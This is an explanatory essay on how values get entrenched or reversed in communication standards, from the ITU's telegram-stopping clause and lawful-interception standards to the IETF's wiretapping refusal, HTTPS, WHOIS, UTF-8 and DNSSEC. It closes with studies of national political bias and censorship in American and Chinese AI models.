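The ITU's rules still let governments stop private telegrams, as the first International Telegraph Convention did in 1865. According to the ITU, twenty states signed that convention in Paris on 17 May 1865 and founded the union that became the ITU. The French text, *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris* (1865), let them stop any private telegram that seemed "dangereuse pour la sécurité de l'État" or contrary to law, public order or morals. The ITU constitution now in force lets them stop any that appears "dangerous to the security of the State or contrary to its laws".

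The wording has survived for 161 years, much longer than the equipment. The 1865 treaty adopted Morse's telegraph apparatus only "provisoirement", or provisionally.

| | 1865 convention | Constitution now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Governments take all necessary measures | Governments take all possible measures, but may pass messages to the authorities to enforce their laws |
| Stopping a private telegram | Allowed, if the government tells the sender at once | Allowed, if the government tells the office of origin at once, unless that seems dangerous to the state |
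| Cutting off other private communications | Not mentioned | Allowed, with no duty to tell anyone |
| Suspending the international service | Allowed, if the government tells the other governments | Allowed on the same condition |

The power now covers every later technology, but the duties that limited it have weakened. The St Petersburg convention of 1875 had already dropped the duty to tell the sender.

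Other controls from 1865 have lost most of their force. At that time, private individuals could send coded telegrams only between states that both allowed them, and had to pay extra for the receiving office to repeat each telegram back. Browsers now encrypt most web traffic without government permission.

Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026. If all of them could vote, 60 could block a change. But this requirement probably isn't why the clause survived, since governments adopted a new constitution in 1992 and amended it at five conferences between 1994 and 2010. In 1998 they revised both paragraphs of the clause but kept the power.

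The ITU's member states did not amend its treaty in 2014, 2018 or 2022, according to the ITU (2023). Only authorised users can so far read the Doha conference's provisional Final Acts, but the disputes that CircleID describes were about the ITU's role in running the internet, not governments' power to stop messages. Governments that censor messages would probably do so without a treaty. The clause granting that power is therefore better evidence of what governments have wanted since 1865 than that a treaty can preserve a value.

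### Wiretapping in telephone standards

Police could once tap a phone by attaching a wire to the line. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made that harder, and in 1994 the US Congress required phone companies to remain able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. European governments agreed on a similar list of requirements in January 1995. ETSI and its American counterparts turned these requirements into technical standards.

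In rough outline, the police give the phone company an order that names a number, and the company enters the number into a system that sets the exchanges to monitor it. When the target makes a call, the exchange sends the police two streams of data, and the target must not be able to notice. One stream records who called whom, when, and often where the phone was, and the other carries a copy of the conversation. The standards fix the format of both streams, so the police can use the same equipment with every company.

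The requirement to intercept calls is the clearest case of a rule that has outlasted the technology it was written for. ETSI put it in the 2G standard in the 1990s. 3GPP carried it into 3G and 4G, then wrote a new set of interception specifications for 5G. Many carriers have since closed their 2G networks.

The interception requirement has also remained in place despite evidence of its dangers. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telecom companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. Neither case led the telephone bodies to drop interception from their standards, and they could hardly have done so on their own because the law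 still required phone companies to provide it.

### The IETF's refusal

The IETF had to take a position on wiretapping once telephone calls began to move onto the internet. In 1999 some members of a group working on a standard for internet-based phone switches asked whether the standard should include wiretapping features. The IETF's leaders invited comments from everyone. In their call for comments, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, they asked whether another organisation would simply do the job if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF would do it more securely.

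Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, but only about fifty posted. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF* quotes Wired's description of "a grim debate" that lasted four months. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. Very few strongly supported adding the features and many opposed it, but a sizeable part of the audience raised their hands to abstain.

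In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, also known as RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It gave three main reasons:

- Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to write features that meet them.
- A wiretap makes a system more complex and gives intruders something to exploit, even when nobody is using it.
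- Police can already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary network equipment, and no engineering solution will let them read traffic that users have properly encrypted.

The policy took no moral position on wiretapping, because the engineers disagreed about it. It also encouraged companies to publish their own interception methods so that others could look for weaknesses.

Cisco published its design for wiretapping in October 2004. The IETF's steering group added a note to the document saying that such designs were "vendor-specific, rather than a topic of standardization for the IETF". Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused to standardise wiretapping, wrote the document with two co-authors. A year later, in the mailing-list thread *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, somebody recommended the IETF's policy as background, and Baker (2005) replied with a link to Cisco's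 design.

That same year the US Federal Communications Commission extended the 1994 law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. American police could therefore intercept communications on the internet despite the refusal, using methods that companies and other standards bodies had designed.

The refusal still stands. The IETF's index lists no later document that replaces or updates it. In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American and British surveillance, the IETF went further and declared mass monitoring an attack that its protocols should resist where possible.

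Users can see some difference between the two traditions. A phone call and a call through an encrypted app may travel over the same radio link. With a warrant, the police can have the phone company copy the whole phone call, but from the encrypted call they usually get little more than addresses, times and the amount of data. The IETF is only partly responsible for this difference, since the app's maker chose to encrypt the call. A standard with compulsory wiretapping features might have made that choice harder.

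### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The IETF had the argument again when it wrote TLS 1.3, the current version of its web encryption protocol. One common method in older versions let a company decrypt recorded traffic to its servers with a single long-lived key. TLS 1.3 removed that method and normally uses a new temporary key for each connection, so someone who steals the server's long-lived key still can't read old traffic.

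Banks and other large companies objected because they had been using the old method to look for fraud, intruders and faults inside their own networks. In 2017 engineers proposed letting a server reuse one key and share it with the company's monitoring equipment. Opponents replied that governments could demand the same key, and some cited the 2000 policy.

The policy's own definition didn't clearly cover the case. It counts something as wiretapping only if all four of these conditions hold:

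1. The sender doesn't know that a third party is receiving the message.
2. None of the recipients know either.
3. The sender would normally expect the message to stay private.
4. The third party is deliberately targeting the sender or the recipient.

A bank that copies traffic arriving at its own servers knows about the copying, so the second condition is not met. For the same reason, forwarding a private email is not wiretapping under the policy. But if a government obtained the bank's key without the bank's knowledge, all four conditions could be met.

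The working group discussed versions of the proposal in 2017 and 2018 but never agreed to adopt one. The IETF published TLS 1.3 without it in August 2018. As in 2000, people who wanted access took their request to another standards body, this time ETSI, which published its own variant that November. In this variant, the server reuses a key that monitoring equipment can hold. ETSI called it eTLS, then changed the name after the IETF objected.

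### Why engineers also resist rules that protect rights

The IETF's refusal to build in wiretapping helped privacy, but a similar attitude has kept out proposals meant to protect people's rights. *The Technology We Choose to Create* studies the campaigners and engineers who set up the IETF-linked research group on human rights. Between 2016 and 2020, Cath took part in 14 IETF meetings, nine of them online, and conducted 65 interviews.

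About 75 people were active in the group between 2014 and 2017, and its meetings sometimes drew 120, but few engineers used its guidance. Cath argues this was because most IETF engineers thought they could not, and should not, prescribe how people use their protocols. They saw standards as voluntary and the human rights proposals as too prescriptive. The policy of 2000 similarly states that the IETF can't ensure that people use its work only in moral or legal ways.

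The IETF's 2004 mission statement, which Cath quotes, is less modest: "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF." An engineer could cite that statement to support the human rights group, or the wiretapping policy to oppose the group.

Network operators reacted similarly in an experiment that ten Oever ran in 2018 and 2019 and describes in *Norm conflict in the governance of complex, transnational, and distributed infrastructures*. Operators in Europe coordinate through RIPE, founded in 1989, which keeps a database of networks and their routing policies. Ten Oever added two labels to the database, one for networks to declare that they respected Europe's data protection law and the other to declare that they followed the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Other networks could then choose to send their traffic through networks that used the labels.

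The chairs of two RIPE working groups said the proposal wasn't technical and belonged before the full meeting. The committee that planned the full meeting said the working groups should discuss it first. The chairs did not answer ten Oever's next message, and nobody responded to the proposal on the groups' mailing lists. In May 2019, one group gave ten Oever five minutes to speak at a meeting in Reykjavik. A senior operator objected that forwarding data involved no such concepts. Another replied that operators already considered nontechnical matters when choosing routes, "money being the most obvious one".

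ten Oever concluded that the operators were defending a rule that networks should connect voluntarily and as widely as possible. They gave four kinds of reason for rejecting the labels:

- **Economic.** Nobody would pay operators or equipment makers to support them.
- **Institutional.** The database was not built for this, and RIPE was not "the routing police".
- **Technical.** They would complicate the routing system.
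- **Supranational.** If RIPE accepted European values, other countries might demand labels for theirs, and the internet could divide along national borders.

The same rule protected governments that censor. In 2017 the African counterpart of RIPE considered a proposal to take internet addresses away from governments that ordered shutdowns. The proposal was rejected. This fits ten Oever's account, because the penalty would have disconnected networks.

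ten Oever tested only one proposal, and it had an obvious weakness, since any network could add itself to either list. Operators might have taken a better proposal more seriously. Cath helped write the human rights group's 2017 guidance and does not treat the findings as universal. Both studies describe attitudes over a few years, so they show how people defend a rule better than they show how long it lasts.

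RIPE's founding documents promoted connections between independent networks at a time when most of its members were scientists. Commercial operators who joined later kept this rule, partly because more connections made their own networks more valuable.

### Rules that changed before the technology

Some rules have ended while the technology they governed stayed in use. From 1998 the US government oversaw ICANN, the domain name coordinator, and changes to the internet's central list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, needed its approval. It had planned to withdraw by 2000, but stayed. In March 2014, with other governments angry about Snowden's revelations, the US government announced that it would hand over its role on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place.

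ICANN and the groups that use its services spent about two years agreeing on arrangements to replace US government oversight. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Domain names kept working as before. The naming system dates from 1983 and is still in use, so here the design has outlasted the government's oversight. The United States still has some influence because ICANN is a California corporation subject to US law.

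The W3C changed its patent rules even faster. In 2001 it published a draft policy that would have allowed patent royalties on some web standards if the terms were reasonable and non-discriminatory. Free-software developers protested that they could not pay a fee for every copy of a program they gave away. The W3C brought some of them into its discussions, dropped the royalty option, and adopted a royalty-free policy that took effect in February 2004.

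Under that policy, companies that help write a standard must license for free any of their patents that it requires, unless they exclude particular patents by a deadline. HTML and the web's other main formats stayed in use throughout. The policy partly continued an older practice, though, because CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, had given the technology away in 1993. Telephone standards bodies, by contrast, still let companies charge royalties.

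### Rules or members

Most of the rules that lasted had the support of some members. Governments benefit from the power to stop messages, and network operators benefit from more connections. The ITU's clause is hard to amend, but the IETF's wiretapping policy has also survived, even though the IETF could replace it with another document. The difficulty of changing a rule therefore can't be the whole explanation.

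The interests of companies don't fully explain the difference over wiretapping either. Ericsson and Huawei employ many of the IETF's authors, who work without interception, but both companies are also major contributors to 3GPP and support interception there. Governments have more influence in the telephone bodies, and national laws oblige phone companies to cooperate. But the IETF's policy also affected its members, since Cisco had to publish its interception design as its own and not as an internet standard.

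A rule can also survive because members disagree. Suppose that in each body 40 per cent of the engineers want interception, 40 per cent oppose it and the rest don't care. If both bodies need broad agreement to change a rule, the IETF won't add interception and 3GPP won't remove it, so each body keeps the rule it started with even though their engineers hold the same mix of views. Something like this happened with TLS 1.3, when the working group couldn't agree on a monitoring proposal and it failed.

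This effect is strongest when a body starts work on a new technology before its members have decided what they want. The IETF was in that position with internet telephony in 1999. The ITU may soon be in the same position with AI, since its members agreed in Doha to advance AI standards for security and interoperability.

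## How entrenched choices have been reversed

Three early technical choices lasted for decades but have since been largely reversed: web pages travelled unencrypted, a public directory called WHOIS listed the home address of anyone who registered a domain, and computers exchanged text in ASCII, a code made for English. DNSSEC, a reform meant to stop forged answers from the domain name system, is almost as old as the web but has mostly stalled.

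### Encrypting the web

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone who ran part of the network between a browser and a website could read or alter a page on the way. In 1994 Netscape introduced HTTPS, which sends the same pages over an encrypted connection, mainly to protect payments and logins. Twenty years later Firefox still loaded fewer than 30 per cent of pages over HTTPS, according to Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*.

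One obstacle was the certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, report that in 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year, and that administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate. Administrators had to repeat this every year or so, and about one certificate in five expired before its owner renewed it.

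In June 2013 newspapers began reporting on surveillance by the US National Security Agency, using documents that Edward Snowden had taken from it. Stephen Farrell, then a member of the IETF's steering group, describes the engineers' reaction in the RFC Editor's *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*. They had known that such surveillance was possible, but its scale alarmed and annoyed them. They discussed it informally in July, opened a mailing list in August and held a crowded plenary in November. A short policy statement drew more than 1,000 emails in its final review, and the IETF published it in May 2014.

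*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig 2014), published as RFC 7258, states that IETF protocols should, where possible, make mass monitoring much more expensive or infeasible. This applies whatever the motive, because a protocol can't keep out criminals while admitting a well-meaning government that uses the same technique. Anyone who proposes a standard must be able to explain how they took mass monitoring into account. Farrell credits the Snowden disclosures with much of the later work on hiding what people look up and which sites they visit, including encryption of the server name. But the IETF doesn't control what anybody installs, so RFC 7258 did not itself encrypt any websites.

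Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority that did most for ordinary websites, began before the disclosures. In 2012 a team from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was working on automatic certificates, as was a team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The two teams joined forces on the project in May 2013.

A program on the website's server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt and receives a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the requester controls the domain. Let's Encrypt then issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the program renews it automatically.

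As a new certificate authority, Let's Encrypt would normally have waited years for most devices to recognise it. Buying an established authority would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million, according to Aas and colleagues. Instead, IdenTrust, an existing authority, agreed in October 2014 to vouch for it, so nearly every browser accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates when the service opened to the public in December 2015.

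Browser makers then made unencrypted HTTP less attractive. They reserved some new features for encrypted pages, and Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, 2017). Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages "Not Secure" from July 2018.

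Running the certificate authority was cheap. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) gives a budget of $1 million for 2015, when it served 300,000 domains, and $4.5 million for 2025, when it served 500 million. The 2025 budget works out to less than one cent per domain. Corporate sponsors have paid most of the cost. Website owners probably spent far more on changing their own servers, but nobody seems to have calculated the total.

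Willison (2025), in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*, reports that the share of Firefox traffic using HTTPS rose from 39 per cent at the start of 2016 to about 80 per cent in December 2025. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, was already reporting more than 80 per cent, so nearly all of the rise came in the first four years.

Free certificates from Let's Encrypt were only part of the reason sites adopted encryption. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 consistently popular sites, of which 62,142 had no encryption in September 2015 and 20,362 had none in January 2019. By then 30,229 used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those had been unencrypted before, other authorities must have supplied more than a quarter of the sites that switched. Smaller sites, with less money and fewer staff, probably depended on Let's Encrypt more.

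### Why measures of encryption differ

Chrome's figures are higher than Firefox's. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 per cent around 2020, then levelled off.

The long-running Firefox series undercounts encryption because of how it handles redirects, errors and cached pages. Kerschbaumer and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, installed new counters and collected four weeks of data in early 2025. They found that 90.4 per cent of page loads started out encrypted and Firefox or the website upgraded another 1.7 per cent. A further 5.5 per cent went to local equipment such as home routers, which can't easily get a certificate, and 2.4 per cent went to public sites without encryption. Excluding local equipment, about 97 per cent of page loads were encrypted, close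 to Chrome's figure for public sites.

Browsing habits also affect the share of page loads that are encrypted. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each open the same nine unencrypted results from an encrypted search page. One opens every result in a new tab, so one of the ten pages loaded is encrypted. The other returns to the search page before opening each new result, so half of the pages loaded are encrypted.

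Encryption is less common when measured by website than by visit, because popular sites are more likely to use it. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* found valid certificates on only 48 per cent of sites under .nl, the Dutch domain that SIDN runs, though about 30 per cent of .nl names are parked and have no real site. Rates also differ by country, with 98 per cent of page loads encrypted in Denmark and 51 per cent in Sudan, according to Mozilla's data.

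Chrome made secure connections the default in October 2026. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks every user for permission before it connects to a site without encryption. The "Not Secure" label had appeared only after the connection, when an observer might already have seen the data. The new setting had been optional since 2022, as Oberoi (2026) notes in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*. Few people would have found it, judging by Firefox, where only about two million users ever turned on a similar option and a third of them turned it off again.

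Under Google's plan, the warning covers only public sites, and users can click through it or switch it off. The default and the outcome have changed, but HTTP still works 32 years after Netscape offered a replacement.

Farrell thinks engineers did much more about spies on the network than about companies that collect data through their own websites and advertisements. Farrell also thinks many of the engineers who were angry at the spies work for such companies.

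### Closing the public directory

WHOIS began in 1982 as an online directory of people who used the ARPANET. ICANN later required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish each owner's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Publishing contact details had suited a small research network, but by then domain owners included bloggers and families, and spammers and stalkers could look up their details.

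European data protection authorities were objecting to the publication of domain owners' details by 2003. Engineers also tried to replace WHOIS, which can't show different details to different people, but their first attempt was too hard to implement. They finished a workable successor, RDAP, in 2015. Meanwhile, some owners paid a proxy service to list its details instead of theirs. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) found that the share of domains with this kind of protection rose from 20.1 per cent in 2013 to 29.2 per cent in 2020.

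The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, forced the change. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. ICANN (2018) concluded that registrars could not obey both the new law and their ICANN contracts. If ICANN did nothing, it could not enforce those contracts, and each registrar would decide for itself what to publish.

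On 17 May, eight days before the deadline, ICANN adopted its *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data*. Registrars still had to collect the same details, but they could show most personal data only to people with a legitimate purpose. The public could no longer see owners' names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, but could still see the country and any organisation's name. Domain Incite's *ICANN approves messy, unfinished Whois policy* reports that ICANN had never before used its power to impose a binding policy from the top down.

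The change went much further than the law required. Interisle estimated that only about 11.5 per cent of domains belonged to people the GDPR protects, yet registrars had hidden the contact details for 57.3 per cent. Together with the proxy services, this left 86.5 per cent of owners unidentifiable through WHOIS. Enom, a large registrar, hid personal data for all its domains by default. Sorting people from companies and Europeans from everyone else takes work, and a mistake could bring a fine, so hiding everything was probably cheaper.

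Much of the burden fell on the people who used the directory. In their *WHOIS User Survey Report 2021*, M3AAWG and APWG, two industry groups that fight spam and phishing, asked ICANN to make companies' details available again and to give access to investigators who need many records at once.

Public access to domain owners' details lasted 36 years and ended within about a week of ICANN's decision. ICANN did not let registrars switch off the old WHOIS service until January 2025, so the value changed almost seven years before the design did.

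### From English-only text to UTF-8

Computers store text as numbers. The American Standard Code for Information Interchange (ASCII), published in 1963, assigned numbers to 128 characters, which covered English letters, digits, punctuation and control signals but not é, ß or any letter of Arabic or Hindi. ASCII needs only seven of the eight bits in a byte, so other countries used the spare bit to add their own characters, but their additions conflicted. The number 233 meant é on a computer in Paris and could mean й on one in Moscow, and a file that mixed French and Russian was very hard to write.

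Unicode, a project that computer companies began in the late 1980s, gives every character in every script its own number. Storing each number in two bytes, the most obvious method, would have doubled the size of English files and broken programs that treated a zero byte as the end of the text.

In September 1992 Ken Thompson and Rob Pike at Bell Labs designed UTF-8, which avoids both problems. It stores each ASCII character as the same single byte and every other character as two to four bytes, none of which can be mistaken for ASCII. The letter A is still stored as 65, while é is stored as 195 followed by 169. Every existing ASCII file was therefore a valid UTF-8 file, and many old programs could pass the new text along without decoding it. Thompson and Pike converted their own operating system within days.

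UTF-8 took longer to spread elsewhere. In 1998 the IETF required new protocols that carry text to support it. It became the most common encoding in Google's index of the web in December 2007, fifteen years after its invention, and had passed 60 per cent of the index by early 2012. By 2025 about 99 per cent of websites used it. No law or scandal prompted the change. A site that switched could serve readers in any language from one set of files, whether or not other sites did the same.

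UTF-8 still favours English slightly. It uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi letter, which took only one byte in the older Indian encoding, but storage is now so cheap that few people notice.

ASCII also survives in the domain name system, which was built around English letters, digits and hyphens. Since 2003 browsers have been able to convert names with other characters into that form, so when a person types münchen.de, the browser looks up xn--mnchen-3ya.de. Scammers can register names with lookalike letters, such as the Cyrillic а, so browsers sometimes show the coded form as a precaution.

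Email addresses have changed least. There is no agreed way to translate the part before the @ sign, so under the IETF's 2012 standard every mail server that handles a message with such an address must support the new format. Many still don't, and people with an address in Hindi or Chinese usually keep an English one as well.

### A reform that stalled

When a browser looks up a site's address in the domain name system, an attacker may be able to send back a false one. DNSSEC is meant to prevent this by letting the owner of a domain sign its records, so that the resolver, the server that looks up names for the user, can check the signature. The IETF published a first version in 1997 and a redesigned one in 2005. The root of the system, on which all the checks depend, has been signed since 2010.

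By the mid-2020s, roughly a third of internet users had resolvers that checked signatures, but only about one .com domain in twenty was signed. Signing a domain gains its owner nothing with users whose resolvers don't check signatures. A mistake in signing can also make the site unreachable for users whose resolvers do check, as happened to some users of Slack, a workplace messaging service, for about a day in 2021. HTTPS has reduced the remaining benefit, because a browser sent to an impostor's address will normally detect that the certificate is wrong.

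DNSSEC might have made certificate authorities unnecessary, because a related standard called DANE, published in 2012, lets domain owners put their encryption keys in their signed domain records. Aas and colleagues found in 2019 that almost no web servers used DANE and no major browser supported it. Browser makers had no reason to add it while so few sites used it, and sites could not rely on it until browsers supported it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing certificates that browsers already accepted. Its founders wanted to encrypt nearly the whole web in about five years, and said in their slides that they hoped to avoid timelines like those of IPv6 and DNSSEC.

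DNSSEC is much more widely used where somebody subsidizes it. SIDN, the .nl registry, has given registrars a discount for signed domains since 2012, and more than half of .nl names are now signed.

### What the successful reversals had in common

| | Encrypted web | Hidden WHOIS data | UTF-8 on the web | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few decisive actors | Browser makers | ICANN | Partly: makers of operating systems and browsers | No: millions of domain owners must act |
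| Works alongside the old system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First movers benefit | Yes, more so once certificates were free | Yes, by avoiding fines | Yes | Very little |
| Outside law | Minor: some governments required it of their own sites | Decisive | None | Minor: some governments required it of their own sites |
| Triggering event | Disclosures of 2013 | Deadline of 2018 | None | Serious flaw found in 2008 |

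Compatibility was probably necessary, but DNSSEC had it and still stalled. DNSSEC also had a triggering event. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how easily an attacker could plant false addresses, and the US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains by the end of 2009. UTF-8 succeeded without any such event. A shock seems to speed up a reform only when people already have reason to adopt it.

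The clearest difference is whether the first to switch benefit from doing so. A law can create that benefit. Before 2018, a registrar that hid its customers' details would have breached its ICANN contract, but afterwards a registrar that published them risked a fine. Money can also create it, as the Dutch discount shows. Early adopters of IPv6 had no such benefit for many years.

Powerful actors mainly affect how quickly an entrenched choice is reversed. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, Google gave certificate authorities just over a hundred days to stop using P-256, a common type of signing key. From 15 March 2027, Google plans to have Chrome show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a P-256 key. Very few website owners can ignore that. But a company with this much power can also keep an old choice in place, as Google did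 with third-party cookies.

The strength of the opposition also mattered. Some internet providers had made money by inserting advertisements into unencrypted pages, and security investigators relied on WHOIS, but neither group controlled browsers or could overrule European law. These are only four cases, all with known outcomes, so they can suggest which conditions matter but can't establish how much each one matters.

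### Designing for later change

Engineers can make a future change easier while they are still writing the first version. In RFC 8170, published in 2017, the Internet Architecture Board advises engineers planning a change to find out what people already use, explain what each group would gain by moving, divide the change into phases, decide how to measure progress and prepare for failure. Engineers following this advice for DNSSEC would have had to explain early on what domain owners gain by signing their domains.

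The board's RFC 9170, from 2021, deals with a different problem, which is that a protocol's spare options can stop working through disuse. Protocols usually include spare options, such as unused version numbers, so that engineers can add features later. Software is supposed to ignore any option it doesn't recognise. But if nobody uses the spare options for ten years, programmers never discover that their software crashes or drops the connection when it receives one. By the time somebody needs the option, too many faulty machines are in use for it to work reliably.

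The server name field added to TLS in 2003 had room for kinds of name other than domain names, but nobody standardised another kind. Software handled this option so inconsistently that engineers eventually gave up on using it. TLS version numbers had a similar problem. Some servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, so a browser that uses TLS 1.3 gives its version as 1.2 and lists the real version elsewhere in its opening message.

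Google's engineers developed a remedy called GREASE, which Chrome began using in 2016 and the IETF published in 2020. It reserves a set of values that will never stand for a real feature. Chrome picks some at random and includes them in its opening message to a server. A correctly written server ignores them, but a faulty one fails as soon as its maker tries it with Chrome, when the fault is still easy to fix.

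A careless programmer could defeat GREASE by making an exception for the reserved values while still rejecting everything else that is new, so RFC 9170 describes regular use of real new features as a better safeguard. GREASE also deals only with technical obstacles, so it would not have helped overcome advertisers' resistance to giving up third-party cookies.

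## Whether values in AI models spread and stay

A protocol affects who can read a message, but an AI model writes the message. People ask models about Taiwan, abortion and which side was right in a war. Officials in Washington and Beijing expect the answers to reflect someone's values.

The American government has said most openly that it wants AI built on its standards and values to spread. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for "leading open models founded on American values". According to R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the plan also tells federal agencies to use standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". *Promoting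 the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), issued the same day as the plan, aims to have American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

American officials use softer language abroad. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, urged governments to adopt American AI. But he said the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in", according to MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

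China's rules mainly govern what its own companies' models may generate. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the 2023 regulations, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid "harming the nation's image". In 2025 the internet regulator ran a campaign to enforce the regulations and reported that companies had got better at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". Beijing is also concerned about foreign influence, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

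Exporting AI will spread values only if models from different places have different values and using the models changes what people think. Even then, the effect will be brief if the values are easy to remove from the models.

### Political answers differ by country

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were also false. For example, one Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist.

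Regulation is the most likely cause. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. The version of ChatGLM in the test also predated the 2023 rules, and it refused the least of the four. But one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove what caused the difference.

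The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

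The language difference weakens the case that Chinese models export Chinese politics, because most people abroad don't use them in Chinese. CAISI is also not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Its test counts Chinese talking points, so it would not detect a bias towards Washington.

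National bias does appear in other tests. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the same policy presented as backed by different countries. Google's Gemini rated the policy much lower when some countries backed it, even on an economic question. DeepSeek's ratings varied little by country when researchers asked it only for a number.

### Everyday morality leans American

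On ordinary moral questions, a model's country of origin matters much less. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of people in both countries had answered. One measures how much people care about values such as loyalty, equality and purity. The researchers used 19 questions from the other, about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable.

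All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, the score for how similar the models' answers were to people's, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

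The first questionnaire is a weaker test of national values, because Chinese participants' answers were, on average, slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a larger margin.

Chinese companies have built models whose answers match the Chinese government's position on Taiwan but resemble American attitudes to divorce. It is unclear why. The reason may be that much of the available training text is in English, and some companies may also have trained their models on American models' answers. In either case, a country that adopts Chinese AI could still import mostly American attitudes to private life.

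### Where the differences come from

Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, the company teaches it to behave as an assistant, using example answers and ratings of the model's answers.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training. They gave each model descriptions of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral on China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

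Six of the seven models shifted in the direction their maker's nationality would suggest. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi, another Chinese model, shifted slightly away from China.

Pretraining can also carry one government's influence into another country's models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that training data included material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they gave an open-weight model extra training on such material, it became more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models in the same study, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing when asked in Chinese than in English.

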